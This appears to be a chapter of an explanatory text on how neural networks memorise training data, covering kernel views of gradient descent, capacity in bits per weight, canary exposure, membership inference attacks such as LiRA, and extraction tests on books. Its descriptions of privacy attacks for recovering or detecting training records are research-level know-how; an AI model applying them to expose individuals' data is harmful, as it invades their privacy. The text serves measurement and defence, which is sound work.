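A network behaves most like k-NN when it generalises well, which may seem odd because k-NN is the standard example of memorisation. The choice of k = 30 helps to explain this. A training image would automatically get its own label back with k = 1, but with k = 30 its own label is only one vote in 30, so k-NN gives the right answer only if the network has put the image near others with the same label.

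A network trained on true labels learns to group photographs of ships together. A new photograph of a ship lands in that group, so its nearest neighbours and the last layer both give the label "ship". If the labels are random, the last few layers must group unrelated photographs that happen to share a label. Nothing about a new photograph would place it inside any of these groups, and if it lands between them, its neighbours and the last layer can easily give different labels. Agreement between the two on new images therefore suggests that the network's grouping also works outside the training set.

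Cohen and colleagues conclude that deep networks approximate a nearest-neighbour decision in the embedding space. That is a fair description of the outputs, but it doesn't show that the network looks up stored examples. The logistic regression agreed with the network just as closely, and it stores no examples. The k-NN rule also needed a separate file with the embeddings of all the training images, which someone with only the network wouldn't have.

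Another experiment suggests that a lookup can add something a network doesn't already do. In *ResMem*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network, calculated its error on each training example, and stored these errors in a k-NN model. For a new input, they added the average error of the nearest training examples to the network's prediction. This improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 photographs and on predicting web text. The gain was largest when the network was small or the training set was very large, which made memorising hard for the network itself. However, the combined system stores training examples explicitly, as a nearest-neighbour method does.

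### Different networks memorise in different ways

k-NN always produces the same model when given the same data, k and distance measure. Gu and Tresp tested whether this is also true of neural networks. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10: two with the same design but different random starting weights, one larger version and one with a different design. They then trained all four again on random labels. Every network reached 100% training accuracy both times.

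Comparing these networks on ordinary photographs might not reveal what each had memorised. Gu and Tresp therefore used an image generator to search for pictures that made the first network as confident as possible in each class. They then ran the other networks on these pictures and measured how much the predictions differed.

The networks trained on true labels gave almost identical predictions, whatever their design or starting weights. The networks trained on random labels disagreed strongly, even when only the starting weights differed. Gu and Tresp summarise this as "One way to Learn" and "N ways to Memorize", and conclude that networks and k-NN are qualitatively different.

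This is compatible with the results of Cohen and colleagues, who found that a network resembles k-NN on new images when it has learned real patterns. In Gu and Tresp's experiment, networks that learned real patterns also resembled one another. Networks differ from k-NN when there are no patterns to learn. Two networks trained on the same randomly labelled photographs agree on those photographs but can differ on any others, whereas two 1-NN models trained on them would give the same answer to every query.

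Gu and Tresp used one set of photographs and only four networks in each condition, and they compared the networks' predictions rather than which records each had retained. Their findings still suggest that the result of a privacy test on one trained network may not apply exactly to another trained on the same records.

### Gradient descent as a kernel method

In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) proved that the output of a network trained by gradient descent can take the same form as the kernel predictor in the previous section, a sum over all the training examples. This result seems to make networks much more similar to methods that store their data.

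The derivation is short. Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, and let ∇f(x) be the list of slopes that show how this output would change if each weight increased slightly. One training step changes the weights by

−η Σ Lᵢ′ ∇f(xᵢ),

where Lᵢ′ is the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output for that example. If the step is small, the output for a new input x changes by the product of its own slopes and the change in the weights:

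−η Σ Lᵢ′ ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ).

The dot product ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ) is large when the changes in the weights that would raise the output for xᵢ would also raise it for x. It therefore works as a measure of similarity. Adding up all the steps gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where f₀ is the untrained network, K is the similarity added up over the whole of training, and aᵢ is the average of −Lᵢ′, with more weight on the moments when x and xᵢ were most similar. Domingos calls K the path kernel.

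In the two-weight clinic model, the slopes are just the inputs, so the similarity between two patients is the dot product of their inputs. The final weights are

(1, −2) = 3 × (1, 0) − 2 × (1, 1),

where the 3 is the combined contribution of the 99 patients without the variant and the −2 is the contribution of the patient who has it. For her, the formula gives 3 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −1, which is the right label.

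#### Why the weights don't list the examples

Domingos describes a network's weights as "a superposition of the training examples", and in the clinic model that is literally true. But nobody could recover the list of patients from the weights (1, −2), because training would end with exactly the same weights if there had been nine healthy patients instead of 99. The weights do suggest that somebody with the variant was ill, which could harm the only person in town who has it.

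Large networks have many more weights, but there are other obstacles to reconstructing their training examples. Calculating K requires the training examples and the weights at every stage of training, but the finished file contains only the final weights. The coefficients aᵢ also change with the input x, as Domingos notes, whereas in an ordinary kernel predictor they are fixed numbers in the file. The reconstruction theorem of Barzilai and colleagues requires a known kernel and fixed coefficients, so it doesn't apply here. However, Haim and colleagues reconstructed some training images from small networks by other means.

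The path kernel also measures similarity differently from ordinary k-NN. With a standard Gaussian kernel, the closest training examples are responsible for the model's response, as *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains. The path kernel can treat two inputs that look completely different as similar if the model's outputs for them depend on the weights in the same way.

Domingos argues that the theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new ways to represent data. That seems too strong, because the path kernel depends on the weights during training and therefore on the data, whereas the developer of an ordinary kernel method usually chooses the similarity measure in advance. Guo, He and Morel (2026) note in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* that practical networks consistently outperform similar kernel methods with a fixed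 kernel.

Domingos proved the theorem for infinitely small training steps. In practice, developers use finite steps, compute each one from a random batch of examples, and often use methods such as momentum and Adam, which combine the current gradient with earlier ones. Guo and colleagues extended the theorem to these methods, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the step size. Their result describes the average output over all random choices of batches, rather than the output of any one trained network. It also assumes smooth networks, which excludes those built with ReLU, a very common component whose graph has a sharp corner.

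### How much a network can store

Even if a network's weights combine contributions from all its training examples, they don't have room for all the details. Morris and colleagues estimated a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight using random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from a list of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits, so a sequence takes 704.

A model that assigns a probability p to a sequence can compress it to −log₂ p bits. If a trained model compresses a sequence from 704 bits to 100, it must have stored 604 bits about that sequence. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over the training set and repeated the experiment with larger training sets. The total rose and then levelled off, and they took this maximum as the model's capacity. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits held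 no training data.

At this rate, the 8-billion-weight model that Morris and colleagues cite has room for about 3.6 gigabytes, or 28.8 billion bits. Spread evenly over its training text of 15 trillion tokens, that is

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token.

At that rate, a 64-token passage would get about an eighth of a bit, which isn't enough to store the answer to a yes-or-no question about it. If the model instead used its whole capacity to store random 64-token sequences perfectly, it could hold about 41 million of them, which together would have 0.02% as many tokens as its training text. Ordinary text is more predictable and takes fewer bits, so the share could be higher, but the model would still have to leave out most of the details.

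A k-NN model doesn't face this limit because its file grows with every record. A network has a fixed number of weights, so it can store only some of the information in a large dataset. When Morris and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of real text, the models memorised more until they reached their capacity. With still more text, they memorised less about individual passages and became better at predicting new ones.

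#### Other estimates

Other measurements from 2026 give different figures, partly because they count different things. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained models on random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the smallest model that could learn them all. For the larger sets, the smallest models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight.

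Basareh and colleagues also report that capacity grows exponentially with the width of the network if the table that holds an embedding for every name is left out of the count. In their largest experiment, this table contained 99% of all the weights. When they counted every weight, the number of bits per weight levelled off at about 2.

Song and Ye measured only 0.785 bits per weight when their small transformers had to memorise random answers. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to a model that had already learned ordinary text. They measured 3.95 bits per weight when they trained all the model's weights. They also tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train for a particular purpose while leaving the main model unchanged.

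| Measurement | What the model memorised | Bits per weight | Total for 8 billion weights at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.6 | 3.6 GB |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.04–2.19 | 2.0–2.2 GB |
| Song and Ye | Random answers | 0.785 | 0.8 GB |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights | Random tokens | 3.95 | 4.0 GB |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random tokens | 2.0–3.4 | – |

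The last column is an extrapolation, because most of these experiments used models with fewer than 20 million weights. The figures also depend on the training method. Tan and colleagues got readings 14 to 34% lower when they trained for a sixteenth as long, and Basareh and colleagues needed much larger models when they tuned fewer training settings. So all the figures are better seen as amounts that models have stored than as strict upper limits. Even the highest total in the table is less than a thousandth of the 7 terabytes of training text.

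Even a small adapter can hold a lot of personal data. One adapter with 197,000 weights could hold about 84 kilobytes at 3.4 bits per weight, enough for some 20,000 phone numbers. Developers often share adapters as separate files, and Tan and colleagues point out that the training data may include clinical notes or customer conversations.

What an adapter retains also depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in the training answers for some tasks. An adapter trained to reproduce the answers stored 92% of the information in the secrets. One trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own successful attempts, stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so got no reward for one.

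### Where memorised content sits

If a network stored all its memorised records in one part, a developer might be able to remove it. For several years, many researchers thought the records were in the last layers. Wei and colleagues call this inference reasonable, since early layers tend to learn common patterns and later ones specialise. It also seems to follow from the random-label experiment by Cohen and colleagues, where k-NN could recover the labels only from the last few layers.

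Maini and colleagues tested this idea more directly. They gave 10% of the training images wrong labels and trained image networks until the networks had memorised those labels. They then reset one layer to its starting weights and retrained that layer on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The information needed to reproduce those labels must therefore have been in the other layers.

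The two findings can both be right, because Cohen and colleagues looked at where a memorised label becomes readable, while Maini and colleagues looked at which weights the network needs to produce it. Earlier layers can carry information that distinguishes an odd image, and later layers can turn that information into a label.

Maini and colleagues also switched off individual units, the small components that make up each layer. Switching off about five units, scattered over several layers, was often enough to change the prediction for a memorised image. Changing the prediction for a correctly labelled image took more units. This suggests that the network relies on a few units for an exception and on many for a common pattern.

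Findings for language models are less consistent. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes one study that linked memorised passages to a component in the lower layers and another that reduced memorisation by switching off components in the highest layers. It also notes that a whole paragraph is not stored at a single point, because many tokens can trigger parts of it and the model fills the gaps with its general knowledge of language.

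Eichin and colleagues found that the training steps that helped Pythia models memorise a passage affected the whole network, but their effects were strongest in the lower layers. The effects were also stronger in the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, than in the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Tan and colleagues similarly found that adapters attached to MLP layers stored about 50% more per weight than adapters of similar size attached to attention layers.

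Eichin and colleagues then ranked the weights outside the embedding table by how much each had helped the model learn the memorised passages in their sample. In the billion-weight model, setting the top-ranked weights to zero stopped it from reproducing any of the passages. This took no more than 2 in every 100,000 weights, and the model's predictions on other text became only slightly worse.

Removing these weights may not delete the memorised text. Most of them were in attention layers, even though the learning had been strongest in MLP layers. In models with up to a billion weights, switching off a single attention component was enough to stop the model from reproducing memorised passages. Many passages may depend on the same component for recall. If so, switching it off could block recall while much of their content stays in other weights. Eichin and colleagues tested only whether the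 model still produced the passages, and they say the method's wider effects are unclear.

The method also can't list what a model has memorised, because it has to start from known passages and rank weights by their effect on that text. One can point to the bits that make up a document on a computer's disk, but *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that this is generally impossible in a model's weights.

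## How memorisation of a single example is measured

Researchers test whether a network has memorised a particular record by looking for the record's effect on the network's behaviour. A network may predict a record well because it has memorised it or because the record is easy to predict. To tell which, researchers need to estimate how the network would have behaved without that record in its training data, and the main measures differ in how they make this estimate.

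### Retraining without the example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned label memorisation into a score. For a training method A, a training set S and an example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the score is

mem(A, S, i) = P(the model gives xᵢ the label yᵢ after training on S) − P(the model gives xᵢ the label yᵢ after training on S without example i).

The formula uses probabilities because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so repeated runs can give different answers. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when its score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5.

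A k-NN model always gives the same answer from the same records, so each probability is 0 or 1. The clinic's 1-NN model gets the 45-year-old's label right only with that patient's own record, so this patient scores 1 − 0 = 1. It gets the 33-year-old's label right with or without that patient's record, so the 33-year-old scores 1 − 1 = 0. The model stores both records, but the score measures only how much the right answer depends on each one.

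A record that scores 0 can still affect the answers to other queries. The 36-year-old's record also scores 0, but removing it would change the answer for age 40 from "healthy" to "ill". Someone who knew the other five records could use that query to find out whether the 36-year-old was in the file. Duplicates can also hide memorisation. If the clinic had stored two ill 45-year-olds, removing either record would not change the answer for age 45, because the other would remain, so both would score 0.

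The six scores average 1/6, which equals the gap between 1-NN's accuracy on its own training data (100%) and its accuracy on the same patients when each patient's own record is left out (five out of six). Feldman shows that this holds in general: over random choices of training set, the expected average score equals the expected gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. A network that gets 100% of its training labels right and 70% of new ones has an average score of about 0.3. Even a gap of one percentage point is consistent with 500 fully memorised labels in a training set of 50,000.

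Scoring every example exactly would mean retraining the model many times for each one. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, made the calculation practical with an estimate that they found to be about as accurate. Researchers train many networks, each on a random part of the data. For each example, they then compare the networks that were trained on it with those that weren't, so they can use the same set of networks for every example.

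Even so, only someone with the training data can compute the score, and it is an average over many training runs rather than a measurement of one finished model. It also measures memorisation of only the label, not the rest of the record.

### Planting secrets in the training data

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, measured how well language models retain content. They planted artificial secrets, called canaries, in the training text:

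1. Choose a sentence with a gap, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
2. Fill the gap at random and add the sentence to the training data.
3. Train the model in the usual way.
4. Rank all the possible fillings by the probability the model gives them, with the most probable first.

The canary's exposure is

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ (rank),

where |R| is the number of possible fillings. Nine digits give a billion fillings, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. A secret that ranks first therefore has an exposure of 29.9 bits. One that ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1, and one that ranks last has an exposure of 0. Each extra bit halves the number of fillings an attacker has to try before reaching the secret.

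This measure needs no second model for comparison, because the canary's filling was chosen at random. If the model had retained nothing about the canary, every rank would be equally likely. An exposure of 10 or more would occur by chance in about one test in 1,000, and the canary would rank first among a billion fillings in one test in a billion.

In one experiment, the planted number 281265017 ranked first. The runner-up differed by one digit and had about one-fifteenth the probability. Yet the most probable first digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a user who let the model finish the sentence would probably not have seen the secret. Exposure measures what an attacker could find by comparing complete fillings. Carlini and colleagues wrote a search program that explores the most probable partial fillings first. It found a memorised nine-digit canary after about 100,000 queries instead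 of a billion.

The researchers also tested whether high exposure means that a canary can be extracted. For canaries with about a billion possible fillings, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. These estimates can exceed the true maximum of 29.9 because the researchers fitted a curve to a sample of fillings instead of ranking all of them.

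#### What the canaries showed

Even the smallest models memorised single examples. One had about 600,000 weights and was trained on 5 megabytes of financial news, plus one sentence containing a US social security number. Given the prompt "My social security number is 078-", it produced the remaining digits. A planted number still ranked first after the researchers rounded the weights to 8 bits each, which reduced them to 600 kilobytes in total. That is too small to hold a copy of the training text, which took up 1.7 megabytes even when compressed.

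Overfitting did not cause this memorisation. In a model trained on a twentieth of the news text, exposure rose while predictions on new text were still improving, and it peaked in the same pass through the data that gave the best predictions. Weight decay and dropout, two standard measures against overfitting, did not reduce exposure. Differentially private training, which limits each example's effect on a training step and adds random noise, cut exposure from 31 to between about 1 and 3. The best private model had a loss of 1.26 on new text, compared with 1.17 without the protection.

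Memorisation depended heavily on how often a canary appeared and how large the dataset was. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a canary that appeared four times. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests ways to finish a sentence in an email, was trained on billions of word sequences from users' messages. It showed no measurable memorisation of canaries that appeared once or a few times. A canary that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, which was too low for the search to recover it.

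Planted numbers are artificial, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for real ones in the energy company Enron's emails, which a US regulator had published. They trained a separate model on the emails of each employee who had sent a credit card or social security number. Their search recovered three of the ten numbers they tested.

Card numbers suit this method because they have a fixed format and an obvious list of alternatives. Most of what people write, such as a diary entry or a description of an illness, has neither, so its exposure is hard to define. Canaries also measure only how readily a training method memorises a certain kind of text, not which real records a model has retained.

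### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a record the attacker already has was in a finished model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed how to do this using only queries to the model. Models often behave differently on examples from their training data, for instance by giving more confident answers. The researchers didn't know what this difference looked like in the model they were attacking, so they trained several "shadow models" to imitate that model. Because they knew which records each shadow model had trained on, they could use the shadow models' outputs to train a classifier to recognise the difference.

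They tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's online services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. For a typical class of shoppers, it correctly judged whether a record was in the training data 94% of the time for Google and 74% for Amazon, compared with 50% for guessing. On hospital discharge records, it was right more than 70% of the time. If a model's training data came only from people with a certain disease, correctly identifying someone's record as part of that data would reveal their diagnosis.

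#### Why average accuracy misleads

The simplest attack uses no shadow models and labels a record a member of the training set whenever the model's loss on it is low. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested this attack in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, on an image network trained on half of the CIFAR-10 photographs. It was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where its "member" labels should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It correctly labelled all of the 1% with the highest loss as non-members.

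*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* illustrates the problem with average accuracy using two imaginary attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random about everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about each user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first seriously harms anyone's privacy.

The true-positive rate and the false-positive rate are more informative. The first is the share of members that an attack flags, and the second is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. Suppose a model was trained on the records of 1,000 people in a city of 100,000, and an attacker tests everyone in the city. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the attack wrongly flags 9,900 people. Even if it also flags all 1,000 members, more than nine in ten of the people it flags are non-members. The attacker needs a very low false-positive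 rate before a flag is strong evidence of membership.

#### Likelihood-ratio tests

A low loss is weak evidence because some records are easy to predict anyway. The attack that Carlini, Chien and colleagues developed, LiRA, therefore judges each record by its own standard. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record in question and half without, and notes the probability p that each gives to the record's correct label. The formula ln(p/(1 − p)) turns these probabilities into scores that roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models that had the record and another to those that didn't, then computes

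Λ = (height of the "with" curve at the target model's score) ÷ (height of the "without" curve at the same score).

Suppose models trained without the record typically give the correct label a probability of 50%, and models trained with it 95%. The curves are then centred at about 0 and 3. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and the target model's score is 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of 92%, the ratio is e³, so this output would be about 20 times more likely if the record had been in the training data than if it had not. For an easy record that every shadow model predicts with 92% probability, the same output would provide no evidence either way.

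The difference between attacks is far clearer at a low false-positive rate than in average accuracy. These are results for CIFAR-10, including an older attack that makes confident guesses only about outliers:

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
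| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

In the city of 100,000, an attack with LiRA's rates would flag 84 members and 99 other people. A flagged person would still be slightly more likely not to be a member, but their chance of being one would have risen from 1% to about 46%.

An attack's success rate also depends on what the experimenters keep fixed. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game that researchers repeat many times. They can measure the risk to one person by keeping that person's record fixed and changing the rest of the training data, or measure how much a model leaks on average by keeping the model fixed and changing the records. A company could correctly report a low average for its model while a few people in the data were easy to identify.

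#### Results for large language models

Many of the impressive early results on language models came from flawed tests. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a simple word-counting program, with no access to the language model, could find 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate. The program detected changes in writing over time, and the attacks may have done the same.

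To avoid this, Wang and colleagues used saved copies of Pythia models from partway through training. Because the training text was shuffled, passages from before the save differed from later ones only in that the model had already been trained on them. Word-counting programs could no longer tell the two groups apart, and neither could six published attacks on models with up to 2.8 billion weights. Researchers usually summarise such results by the AUC, the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and all the attacks scored between 0.48 and 0.52.

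None of those attacks used shadow models, which take a great deal of compute to train at this scale. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used them in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights and attacking them with LiRA. For models that had seen each passage once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, so the attack did detect membership, but only weakly. With ten passes through the data, the AUC reached 0.80 on a model with 140 million weights.

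Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closest to isolating the effect of one document. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo 2 models and the order in which they see it. Banaei and colleagues repeated a late stage of training for the version with a billion weights, but swapped in 7,814 documents of their own, each chosen at random from a pair of similar documents. The institute's original model, trained without the swaps, served as the control.

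When the researchers added a new document to the training data once, the model's probability for each token in it rose by about 2% on average, relative to the document's partner. For scientific papers they had never added, the probability rose by about 4%, because the model had trained on similar papers. An attacker therefore could not conclude that the model had trained on a certain paper just because it had become better at predicting that paper.

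Even with the original model for comparison, which no real attacker would have, the main test found only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false-positive rate. In the city example, these rates would give 38 correct accusations and 990 false ones. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of document raised the share found to 31.4%. Repetition helped much more, and the test began to find most papers when they were inserted between four and eight times.

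Evidence also adds up across documents. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues could detect that the model had trained on the collection 80% of the time, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. With only an earlier public version of the model for comparison, they needed 87 pairs. A publisher with a hundred articles, and similar articles that were certainly not in the training data, is therefore much better placed to prove that a model trained on its work than a person with one blog post. Most of the trace survived the additional training that turns a basic language model into a chatbot.

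A passage can be detectable as training data and still be hard to extract from the model. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 passages that their attack ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. Extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Failing to detect a passage is only weak evidence that the model kept no trace of it, because a test with a better comparison model might find one.

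### Comparing an output with similar unseen text

A language model can reproduce a training passage word for word for reasons other than memorisation. Morris and colleagues' arithmetic example was one such case, and Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found many more in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They filtered passages out of the training data, and models could still complete some of them exactly. Examples include the rest of the alphabet, a run of December dates and a list of US presidents with their terms of office. Some researchers took such results to mean that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation.

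Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, reply that a match can be good evidence if the model is much less likely to produce comparable text from outside its training data. They also object that the model may have seen near-copies of the filtered passages, which is plausible for a list of presidents. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the filtering experiment and gives this objection some support. It reports that many of the passages its model had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate, which tend to exist in many slightly different versions.

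#### The conformal test

Cooper and colleagues' test works as follows:

1. Take a passage from the training data and split it into an opening and an ending.
2. Collect N control passages of the same kind and length that were not in the training data.
3. For each passage, multiply together the probabilities that the model gives to the successive tokens of the ending. The product is the passage's score.
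4. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate α, and compute K = α(N + 1), rounded down.
5. Set the threshold at the K-th highest control score, and count the training passage as memorised only if it scores higher.

If a passage was not in the training data and is otherwise like the controls, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all N + 1 passages, so its chance of landing in the top K is at most K/(N + 1). With 5,000 controls and α = 0.1%, K is 5 and the false-positive rate is at most 5/5,001. Exposure uses the same reasoning about ranks, but its controls are random digits instead of real text.

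The false-alarm rate applies to each passage separately, so a researcher who tested 5,000 passages the model had never seen would expect about five false alarms. A passage that scores below the threshold may still be memorised in a way this prompt doesn't reveal.

#### Results on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues tested the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and, as controls, 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the next 10 tokens exactly. It did for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls, which is the false-positive rate. A study without controls would have counted all the matches on training passages as memorised, although predictability alone could account for about a quarter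 of them.

Long matches are rarer than short ones but much stronger evidence of memorisation. With 50-token endings, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages but only 0.04% of the control passages. The control figure came from a single passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

The threshold depends on the length of the ending. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token ending needs a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, because the model gives some short endings a probability close to 1 even when they were not in its training data. For a 50-token ending, a probability of about one in 100,000 is enough.

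The test also accounts for prompts that contain the answer. When Cooper and colleagues asked a chatbot version of the model to repeat a passage from the prompt, it repeated 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of non-training passages. These rates are nearly the same, so the repetition is not evidence of memorisation.

The result depends on how well the controls match the members. Cooper and colleagues separated members from non-members by date, the same approach that ruined the earlier Wikipedia benchmark, though their dates are much closer together. If the 2024 entries cover newer and less predictable subjects, the threshold will be too low and the test will overestimate memorisation. Controls that quote older text raise the threshold and have the opposite effect. The 24% figure is therefore better read as an estimate for this model and these passages than as a general rate of false matches.

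#### Results on whole books

A single book has no population of similar passages to sample, so Cooper and colleagues compared it with a later book by the same author. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on four books in its training data. For *The Hunger Games*, the control was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which Suzanne Collins published after the training data ended. They divided each book into overlapping windows, used 50 tokens from each window as the prompt and calculated the probability of the next 50. After removing quotations from older works such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", they used the highest probability in the later book as the threshold.

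The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. They are tiny because each is a product of 50 probabilities. A score of 10⁻²⁷ corresponds to about 29% per token, and 10⁻²¹ to about 38%. Even the most predictable 50 tokens of an unseen novel contain many words that the model would probably not have generated.

By this standard, the model had memorised more of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%) than of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) or Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). It had memorised almost nothing of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, even though it was also trained on that book. These results have no guaranteed false-positive rate, since each threshold comes from one other book and the windows overlap. But they don't depend much on the exact threshold. When the researchers required scores 100,000 times higher, the shares for the first three books were still 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

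Most of this text would never appear in a user's chat. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95% confidence, which at 1,000 attempts per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Researchers can measure memorisation of such a passage only because they have the book and can calculate each token's probability directly. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for passages that pass the comparison with the controls and that someone could also obtain in a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ in each 50-token ending.

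## Why rare examples are memorised, and whether accuracy requires it

Image networks often get nearly all their training labels right but a much smaller share of new ones, so they must have memorised many labels. Feldman argued that on many real datasets, a model that doesn't memorise its rare examples will be less accurate on new ones. This contradicts the traditional advice to prevent memorisation, which is based on the idea that fitting very unusual or mislabelled examples should make a model worse.

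### The long-tail argument

Feldman starts by observing that a class is a mixture of many subgroups. Photographs of birds, for example, show hundreds of species, close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. In any such dataset, some rare subgroups will appear exactly once, as singletons.

If nothing else in the data predicts a singleton's label, the model can get it right only by memorising it. Whether that helps with new inputs depends on how common the singleton's subgroup is. If there are n training examples and the subgroup makes up about one in n of all inputs, other members will turn up from time to time, and the memorised label can improve predictions for all of them. Memorising the label doesn't help with new inputs if the subgroup is far rarer, as with a smudged photograph that resembles no other.

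A single example isn't enough to determine how common its subgroup is. A training method must therefore memorise both useful and useless singletons, or neither. Memorising the useless ones does almost no harm to accuracy, because hardly any new inputs resemble them, so the most accurate policy is to memorise them all.

Feldman gives a simplified case, which we can work through with 1,000 training photographs. Half of all photographs come from 500 subgroups that each make up one in 1,000. The other half come from 500,000 subgroups that each make up one in a million. The training set will contain about 184 singletons from the more common subgroups and about 500 from the very rare ones.

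The subgroups behind the 184 useful singletons account for 18.4% of new photographs. If the model has to guess between two labels, it gets half of these wrong and loses 9.2 percentage points of accuracy. The subgroups behind the other 500 singletons account for only 0.05% of new photographs. Someone who knew the true frequencies could have the model memorise only the 184. Without that information, the model has to memorise all 684 to avoid the loss.

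### The cost of each singleton

Feldman's theorem turns this into an inequality:

err(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that the model gets wrong).

Here err(A) is the expected error of training method A on new data, and opt is the lowest error that any method could achieve from the same amount of data. The factor τ₁ is the expected share of new inputs that come from a subgroup seen exactly once in training. A subgroup with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighting each possible frequency by this probability gives

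τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where E is the average over the frequencies that subgroups can have. In the case of the 1,000 photographs, τ₁ is (184 × 0.001 + 500 × 0.000001) / 684, or about 0.27/n.

Feldman's main example uses the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n. That is five times the frequency of the rarest subgroup, so the average singleton is well worth memorising. About 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, are singletons. With ten equally common labels, a model that guessed the labels of all the singletons would get 90% of them wrong, which adds

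0.9 × 8,500 × 0.47/50,000 ≈ 7%

to its error. The best possible method would have an error of about 15% in this setting, so the model's error would be about 22%.

The result depends on the shape of the tail. Feldman also proves that ignoring singletons barely increases error if no subgroup has a frequency close to 1/n. Every subgroup is then either common enough to appear many times or so rare that it will almost never appear again.

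When a training example is the only one from its subgroup, memorising its label is the best choice as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other, even though it may turn out to be wrong. The expected benefit shrinks as the label becomes less likely to be right. When a mislabelled example belongs to a subgroup with many other members, their labels show the right answer, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

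### Whether one label affects similar inputs

The inequality treats all members of a subgroup as identical, but real photographs almost never repeat exactly. A developer could patch a finished model to mislabel only its training photographs, and its accuracy on new photographs would hardly change. So memorising a label is useful only if it also changes the model's predictions for similar inputs.

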